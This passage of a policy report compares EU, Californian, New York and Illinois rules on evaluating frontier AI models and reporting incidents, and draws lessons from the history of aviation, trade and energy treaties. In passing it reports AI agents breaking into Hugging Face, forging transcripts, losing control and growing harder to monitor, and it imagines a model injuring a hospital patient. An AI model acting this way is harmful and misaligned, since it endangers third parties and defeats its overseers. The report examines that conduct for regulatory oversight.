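A developer that sends an outside body false records under a voluntary arrangement risks little except its reputation, but in the European Union and California it could now face a fine. Lawmakers in both places gave developers a few broad duties and left much of the detail to a voluntary code or to the companies themselves. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

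### How the EU code works

The EU's AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". Any developer that places such a model on the EU market must test it, limit its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. European standards bodies normally supply such detail in harmonised standards, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows them. Standards take years to write, so Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published.

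Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must prove in some other way that it meets them. By contrast, a company could ignore the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call without legal consequences.

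By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

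### Outside evaluation under the code

The Act requires developers to evaluate these models but does not expressly require them to involve outsiders. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model before it goes on the market.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that do not add to the risk, and the company must not foresee any new way the model could cause serious harm. A flagship model that beats its predecessors should not qualify, but the company itself decides whether a model meets these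 conditions.

The other exception covers a company that searches early for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This exception could matter a good deal because few organizations can do this work, and a company that offers poor terms may find none willing to accept them.

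Evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Accenture sells services based on Claude, but it might still pass this test as an evaluator of Anthropic, because a large firm can profit from a client without depending on it.

Under the code, adequate access means that evaluators should receive, "as appropriate", the model's internal activations, raw output probabilities and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering help. The list includes the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, but the words "as appropriate" let a company argue for less.

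The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a shorter test is not automatically a breach. Outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after signing the code. Anthropic must still describe that access in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the "similarly safe" exception. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and may delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. The White House Accord and the Paris Call contain nothing comparable.

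### Serious incidents under the code

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

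A company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It need not report a near miss unless the near miss is part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an American court would not be bound by that rule.

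OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. Under the five-day rule its report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the break-in ended. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI made the connection.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

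So far the Office has relied on its mildest power, requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because he represents developers and 29 August was a Saturday. The Office asked the developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

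Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the EU AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which of them affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

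Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, while the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. OpenAI signed the code, which covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so the code may not help the Commission if the Act does not apply.

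### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. "Large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. These companies write and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can penalize them for breaking their own rules.

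| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to a police or public safety authority |
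| Outside audit | None, but developers disclose how far outsiders took part | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois dates come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028.

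Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a published summary. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This could be a stricter test for Accenture than the EU's.

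Because large developers write their own frameworks, a company with an undemanding one can pass, as under the White House Accord.

### California's first year

The fullest study of the first of these laws is by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose them, then checks what they claim. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say California still has to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. That suggests that the state did not get enough in the first year. (Several of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.)

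The law's definition of a critical safety incident is part of the problem. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California unless its agents' forged transcripts met the test for deception.

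In August, OpenAI asked California to widen its law by requiring companies to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed Californian legislation on frontier models in 2024.

The public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported, because the state will not publish its first anonymized summaries until 2027. The figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI became public through the attorney general's lawsuit.

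A related objection is that California cannot easily tell whether a company follows its own framework. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

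On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that the state go further by setting the baseline safety standards and making independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His recommendations would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Most of them would presumably need new legislation.

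### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that in spring 2028, when all these laws should be in force, a large Californian developer discovers that one of its released models has broken into the computer systems of a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Lyon. The model has disabled equipment and injured a patient, and it is still active. The developer has signed the EU code.

| Deadline | Recipient | Reason |
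|---|---|---|
| One day | An appropriate police or public safety authority, under each of the three state laws | Patients are still in danger |
| Two days | The EU's AI Office | Only if the disruption to the hospitals is serious and irreversible |
| Three days | New York's new office; Illinois' emergency agency and attorney general | Loss of control has caused an injury |
| Five days | The EU's AI Office | A serious cyberattack, if the two-day rule does not apply |
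| Fifteen days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control has caused an injury |

California, where the developer is based, would be the last to receive a full report. None of these reporting rules requires the developer to warn the hospitals, although data protection laws might.

If the agent instead only copied some files and hurt nobody, the state duties would probably not apply, since New York and Illinois largely follow California's approach. Only the AI Office would be due a report, within five days. If the agent was also running on an unreleased prototype, even that duty could be disputed. That case is the closest to what happened at Hugging Face, and it may leave no government with a clear right to a report.

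### Whether the law changed what companies did

Before SB 53 took effect, only three of the 13 companies in a Stanford group's study regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Nobody has published a comparable count since.

The best evidence of a change comes from the European Commission. On 31 July, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, so if the officials were right, the Commission knew within about a day of the discovery. OpenAI's account of its first response does not mention telling any government. The Commission could not yet issue fines, but the Act's reporting duty had applied for almost a year.

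Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, was less satisfied in November. She said that companies did send incident reports, but that the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

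The law's effect on evaluator access is harder to see. OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators into their companies after their chief executives made public promises in September. The AI Office had sent out questions about outside evaluation a few weeks earlier, which may have contributed, but the companies were also under pressure from the press, politicians and their own staff.

Stronger enforcement would need more people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In November 2026 a group of civil society organizations complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depended on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and, where necessary, to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Even a well-staffed office could have trouble evaluating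 an American model if the US government repeated its June ban on foreign access.

### Cost, overlap and federal pre-emption

Supporters of light regulation favor SB 53 for the limits that its critics want to remove. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reports leave room to experiment, whereas fixed technical requirements or approval before release would guard against hypothetical harms. This is a fair argument against fixing test methods in law, since those methods go out of date quickly, but a weaker one against widening the definition of an incident, since the break-ins of 2026 were not hypothetical.

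Reporting costs the companies concerned little. Annual audits cost more, but Illinois requires them only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For a developer of that size, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the developer might well prefer to pay it rather than publish something damaging. The EU's maximum penalty is a more serious threat.

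A better complaint is that the rules overlap, so a company has to compare one event with several definitions and deadlines while it is still trying to stop the damage. A common form would help, and the EU's list of what a report should contain could serve as a model. Illinois has partly addressed the overlap by letting its agency recognize federal rules that are at least as strict, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

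However, there is currently no federal reporting duty to recognize. The two stalled bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Their victory may improve the chances of a new bill, though President Trump could veto it.

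In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, argue that frontier models are sold across the country and that the federal government knows more about threats to national security. But if Congress overrode the state laws without passing strong rules of its own, companies would no longer have a specific legal duty in the United States to report incidents involving frontier models. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, but companies would still face rules that differ by state.

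## Trade, aviation and energy: how provisional arrangements end

Unlike most other interim arrangements on AI, the EU's code of practice has a planned ending, since developers can rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. Governments began work under three older treaties before ratification, with different results. In aviation, a permanent organization replaced a provisional one within two years. In trade, the planned organization was never created, and governments applied a provisional agreement for 47 years. In energy, Russia applied a treaty provisionally, never ratified it, and was ordered to pay about $50 billion to the former shareholders of an oil company.

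### Aviation: a provisional body with a three-year limit

In November 1944 delegates met in Chicago to agree on rules for civil flying after the war. On 7 December they signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which needed 26 ratifications before it could set up a permanent body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The delegates expected the usual delays, according to ICAO's history page, so on the same day they also signed an Interim Agreement that created a provisional organization to do the work in the meantime.

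The Interim Agreement was a binding treaty and, like the convention, needed 26 states to join before it took effect. A government only had to notify the United States that it accepted the agreement, which was usually quicker than ratifying the convention. Twenty-six governments had done so by 6 June 1945, six months after the conference. The convention did not get its 26th ratification until March 1947.

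The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953) reproduces both texts. The provisional organization was "technical and advisory". Its council of up to 21 states could recommend standards in areas such as radio, maps and pilots' licences, but could settle a dispute only if all the parties asked. Members promised to apply its recommendations as rapidly as possible and to send it their agreements on air routes. Members could leave on six months' notice.

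The Interim Agreement also had a rule on accidents, with almost the same wording as the convention's. If an aircraft from one member state crashed in another and somebody died, or the crash pointed to a serious technical defect, the state where it happened had to hold an inquiry. It also had to let the aircraft's home state send observers, and to send that state the report. The rule bound governments nearly two years before the convention took effect. Neither the US–China channel nor the Paris Call gives a government the right to observe an inquiry into an AI incident in another country.

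The provisional organization would last until the convention came into force or another conference agreed on something else, but never longer than three years. ICAO replaced it on 4 April 1947, 14 months before the limit.

#### What the time limit and the permanent text contributed

When the provisional organization's assembly met in May 1946, only eight signatories had ratified the convention, according to ICAO. The assembly urged the others to ratify as soon as possible and to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March 1947. Seven states, including Britain, Australia and India, did so that day, and Spain became the 26th state to deposit four days later. A common date meant that a government did not have to worry about being bound long before its competitors.

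The three-year limit probably encouraged the assembly to choose a date, but the governments finished so early that it is hard to say more.

The permanent text seems to have mattered more. Because governments had already signed it, the staff knew what they were preparing for, and they modelled the provisional bodies on the permanent ones. ICAO's *1945* recounts that Edward Warner, elected president of the interim council in August 1945, stayed on as president of the permanent council until 1957. The Interim Agreement required the provisional organization to hand over its records and property. The interim council's last session ran until 7 May 1947, a month after ICAO came into being, so the work continued without a gap.

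Aviation also had an easier task than trade, because its permanent text could be ratified without settling the hardest questions or winning over one of the most difficult governments. The delegates at Chicago could not agree on several commercial questions, so they gave them to a committee to study rather than hold up the convention. The Soviet Union did not attend the conference and did not join the convention until 1970.

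An interim arrangement should therefore have an expiry date, and governments should agree on the permanent text at the start if they can. An expiry date can do harm if nothing has been agreed to follow it. Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI, for instance, ends after four months, and no agreed terms will replace it. A better contract would set standard terms that apply when the pilot ends, unless both sides agree on others.

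The test-ban treaty is evidence against a strict version of this rule. It had a permanent text from the start, but if its founders had set the Preparatory Commission to close after three years, it would have closed before certifying its first monitoring station. Where ratification could take decades, a review date is safer than a closing date. The rule would look weaker still if arrangements without a closing date generally gave way to permanent ones as quickly as arrangements with one.

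### Trade: a temporary exemption that lasted 47 years

On 30 October 1947, 23 governments concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It contained 45,000 tariff concessions covering about a fifth of world trade, according to *The GATT years*, a history by the World Trade Organization. The governments were also negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization, which they expected to take over most of GATT's rules.

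Several delegations warned that bringing the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade fully into force could take a long time. Eight governments, including the United States and Britain, therefore used a Protocol of Provisional Application to apply it from 1 January 1948. The American president could commit the United States without a new vote in Congress because an existing law let him make trade agreements until June 1948. A proclamation published by the Truman Library cites this authority.

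#### The clause on existing laws

Governments applied the tariff concessions in full. They applied Part II of the agreement, which limited import quotas, discriminatory taxes and other forms of protection, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". The WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* reports the reasons, as a panel of trade experts reconstructed them in 1989. In the panel's account, the drafters thought the new organization would soon replace the arrangement, and changing national laws first would have caused delay and might have prejudged the talks on the charter.

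A broad reading of the clause would have excused almost anything a government did under an old law. In 1949, the member governments narrowed it. For the original members, a law had to date from before 30 October 1947 and be mandatory, so that ministers and officials had no power to act differently. A Brazilian tax that discriminated against foreign goods passed this test that year because only Brazil's congress could change the rates. Norway's limits on imported apples and pears failed it in 1989 because they relied on a 1934 law that allowed the king to restrict imports but did not require him to.

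In 1984 a panel also ruled that a government could not use the exemption to justify moving back from the agreement's rules. The case concerned the "manufacturing clause" in American copyright law, which had protected American printers since 1891. In 1976 Congress set the clause to expire in July 1982, but it later postponed the date. The panel decided that the exemption was a "one-way street" towards the agreement's rules and did not let a government return to its position of 1947, so the United States could not use it to justify the postponement.

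Governments never had to declare which of their laws the clause covered. When the members asked in 1955, 13 replied, and six or seven said they had such laws (the WTO's guide gives both figures). Nobody regarded the answers as complete or binding. When Uruguay brought complaints against 15 countries in the early 1960s, six of them claimed the exemption for some of their measures. A trading partner might therefore learn of an exemption only after complaining.

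#### Why the arrangement lasted

Governments agreed on the charter for the International Trade Organization in Havana in March 1948, but several national legislatures would not ratify it. Opposition was strongest in the US Congress, and in 1950 the American government announced that it would no longer seek its approval. The General Agreement specified what would happen to its rules when the charter entered into force, but it set no deadline in case the charter never did.

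Governments could also have made the General Agreement itself permanent. The WTO's *Article XXVI* explains that this required acceptance by countries with 85 per cent of the members' trade. The United States and Britain each had about 20 per cent of that trade in the table that governments used from 1955, so either could block this alone.

In 1955 the members tried to make permanent acceptance easier by letting a government keep its exemption if it listed the main laws concerned and accepted a yearly review. Only Haiti and Liberia ever accepted the agreement permanently, and Liberia later withdrew. Other governments had little reason to accept it permanently, because they could stay provisional and keep the same exemption without a list or a review.

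A government could leave on sixty days' notice, but only four did: China in 1950, Lebanon and Syria in 1951, and Liberia in 1953. A government could not withdraw from only part of the agreement, so leaving meant losing its right to other countries' tariff cuts. Allowing quick exit was therefore less risky than it would be in an agreement on evaluator access, because a developer gains much less from being inspected than a trading country gains from lower tariffs.

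The short notice and the exemption also suited American politics. *From GATT to WTO* argues that the clause on existing laws let the United States promote freer trade and still break the agreement's rules when it found this necessary.

World trade grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, which the WTO attributes partly to GATT's tariff cuts. As GATT's successor, the WTO is likely to judge it favourably, but it also lists failures. Governments heavily exploited loopholes in agriculture, negotiated an exception for textiles, and turned to subsidies and other forms of protection as tariffs fell.

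The provisional period ended because governments negotiated a larger arrangement, the WTO. It began work in January 1995, and its members accepted a new version of the agreement that bound them permanently. The WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* leaves out the general exemption for existing laws but keeps a separate one for laws that reserve domestic shipping for home-built vessels, which the United States had wanted for its own laws.

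#### A rule for exemptions

An exemption for existing practices should list the practices it covers, exclude any that begin after a cutoff date, forbid backsliding and set an end date. GATT's exemption had a cutoff date from the start, and a panel added the ban on backsliding decades later. The exemption never had a complete list or an end date.

The Paris Call's allowance for existing practices in outside evaluation is looser than GATT's clause because it has no reference date and covers companies' practices as well as laws. The signatories could fix this by publishing what access each developer gave evaluators on the day they adopted the Call and treating that access as the minimum.

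The objection to the rule is that strict terms may keep important parties out. The failed offer of 1955 is weak evidence for this. It came with a list and a review, and hardly anyone accepted it, but governments could refuse it and keep all the benefits. The objection would be much more convincing if leading developers rejected a pledge that required such a list, signed a similar one that did not, and then steadily improved access anyway.

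### Energy: how Russia came to owe $50 billion

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investments in energy and lets investors take a government to arbitration, where a panel of private judges decides the case. Under Article 45, a signatory applies the treaty provisionally until it enters into force for that state, but only as far as this is "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could also declare that it would not apply the treaty provisionally, as Australia and Norway did. Russia signed in December 1994, made no such declaration and never ratified.

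Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian authorities bankrupted Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, by demanding billions of dollars in tax, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Most of the company's assets went to Rosneft, another Russian oil company. Three companies that had together owned most of Yukos began arbitration in The Hague in 2005.

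#### Did provisional application bind Russia?

Russia argued that it had never accepted the arbitration clause. It said that only its parliament could commit it to such a treaty, and that Russian law did not allow private arbitrators to judge disputes about taxes and other acts of public authority. Article 45 excluded anything inconsistent with Russian law, so in Russia's view it excluded the clause. The shareholders replied that Russian law permitted provisional application and that Russia had been free to opt out when it signed.

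The tribunal agreed with Russia that a state could rely on the limit in Article 45 without having made a declaration, but it read the limit narrowly. A state whose law did not permit provisional application at all applied none of the treaty, and any other state applied all of it. Russian law permitted provisional application, so Russia was bound by the whole treaty, including the arbitration clause. The tribunal reasoned that if a signatory could point to its own laws after a dispute began, other states could never be sure what it had agreed to.

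Russia challenged the result in the Dutch courts, which had jurisdiction because the arbitration took place in The Hague.

| Date | Body | Result | View of Article 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Tribunal | The case can go ahead | All or nothing; Russia must apply the whole treaty |
| July 2014 | Tribunal | Russia must pay about $50 billion | Unchanged |
| April 2016 | District court, The Hague | Award set aside | Each provision needs checking against Russian law; the arbitration clause fails |
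| February 2020 | Appeal court, The Hague | Award restored | A provision drops out only if national law bars provisional application of that kind of provision |
| November 2021 | Supreme Court | Appeal judgment quashed over an allegation of fraud | The appeal court's view stands |
| February 2024 | Appeal court, Amsterdam | Fraud claim rejected | Not at issue |
| October 2025 | Supreme Court | Russia's final appeal dismissed | Not at issue |

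The district court's reading fits the words "to the extent" in Article 45 better, because they suggest that a state may apply part of the treaty. The tribunal had the better practical argument, because a foreign company deciding whether to invest could look up Russia's signature but could hardly predict how a court would compare each article of the treaty with Russian law. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by requiring every signatory to list the provisions it would not apply.

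The last four years of litigation were instead about Russia's allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the appeal court had been wrong to reject the allegation as it did, according to JURIST's *Netherlands Supreme Court overturns $50 billion ruling against Russia* (2021). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Russia finally lost because it had raised the allegation too late.

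The Supreme Court called its decision of 17 October 2025 "a definitive end" to the dispute over the award, as AP (2025) reported. By then, Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest. To collect it, the shareholders still have to find Russian state property abroad that courts will let them seize.

#### Protection that continued after Russia left

In August 2009, a few months before the tribunal's decision on jurisdiction, Russia gave notice that it would not become a party to the treaty. Its provisional application ended sixty days later, in October. A GATT member was free of that agreement after sixty days' notice, but Article 45 of the energy treaty protects existing investments for another twenty years after a signatory ends provisional application. A company that invested in Russian energy in 2005 could therefore bring a claim over a seizure in 2028, although Russia never ratified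 the treaty.

The Yukos shareholders did not need this extension because they had begun their case four years before Russia left, but it matters for investors with later disputes. Long protection makes sense for a pipeline or an oil field, which takes decades to pay for itself and which the owner cannot move when a government changes its policy.

An AI agreement would need a similar clause for only a few duties, such as preserving logs and not retaliating against evaluators, and a few years would be enough for most of them. Such a clause would at least have left the inspectors in Iran with a legal claim to the recordings made before access ended.

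#### A rule for saying what binds

A provisional arrangement should state which provisions bind from the first day, require each party to declare any limits in its own law when it signs, and list the duties that continue after a party leaves. Canada and the EU did much of this when they began to apply their trade agreement provisionally in 2017. They specified which parts would apply and left out most of the rules on investment protection, including the new investment court. For AI, two governments could immediately apply a duty to report incidents and delay the dispute clause until ratification, as long as they put this in writing.

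Clarity might also put governments off. Australia and Norway chose not to apply the Energy Charter Treaty provisionally when they had a clear way to refuse, and Russia might have done the same if its negotiators had been told that signing could cost $50 billion. If governments regularly refused clear terms but signed vague ones and kept to them, vagueness would be worth its legal risks. GATT gives some support to this view, because members relied on it for decades even though its legal status in the United States was uncertain. *From GATT to WTO* maintains that it was not a treaty, while both sides in a 1992 dispute accepted it as part of American federal law.

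The Yukos case also doesn't show that clear drafting would have prevented most of the litigation. The courts spent 2021 to 2025 on the fraud allegation, which had nothing to do with Article 45, and a state facing an award of this size would probably have looked for other grounds to contest it.
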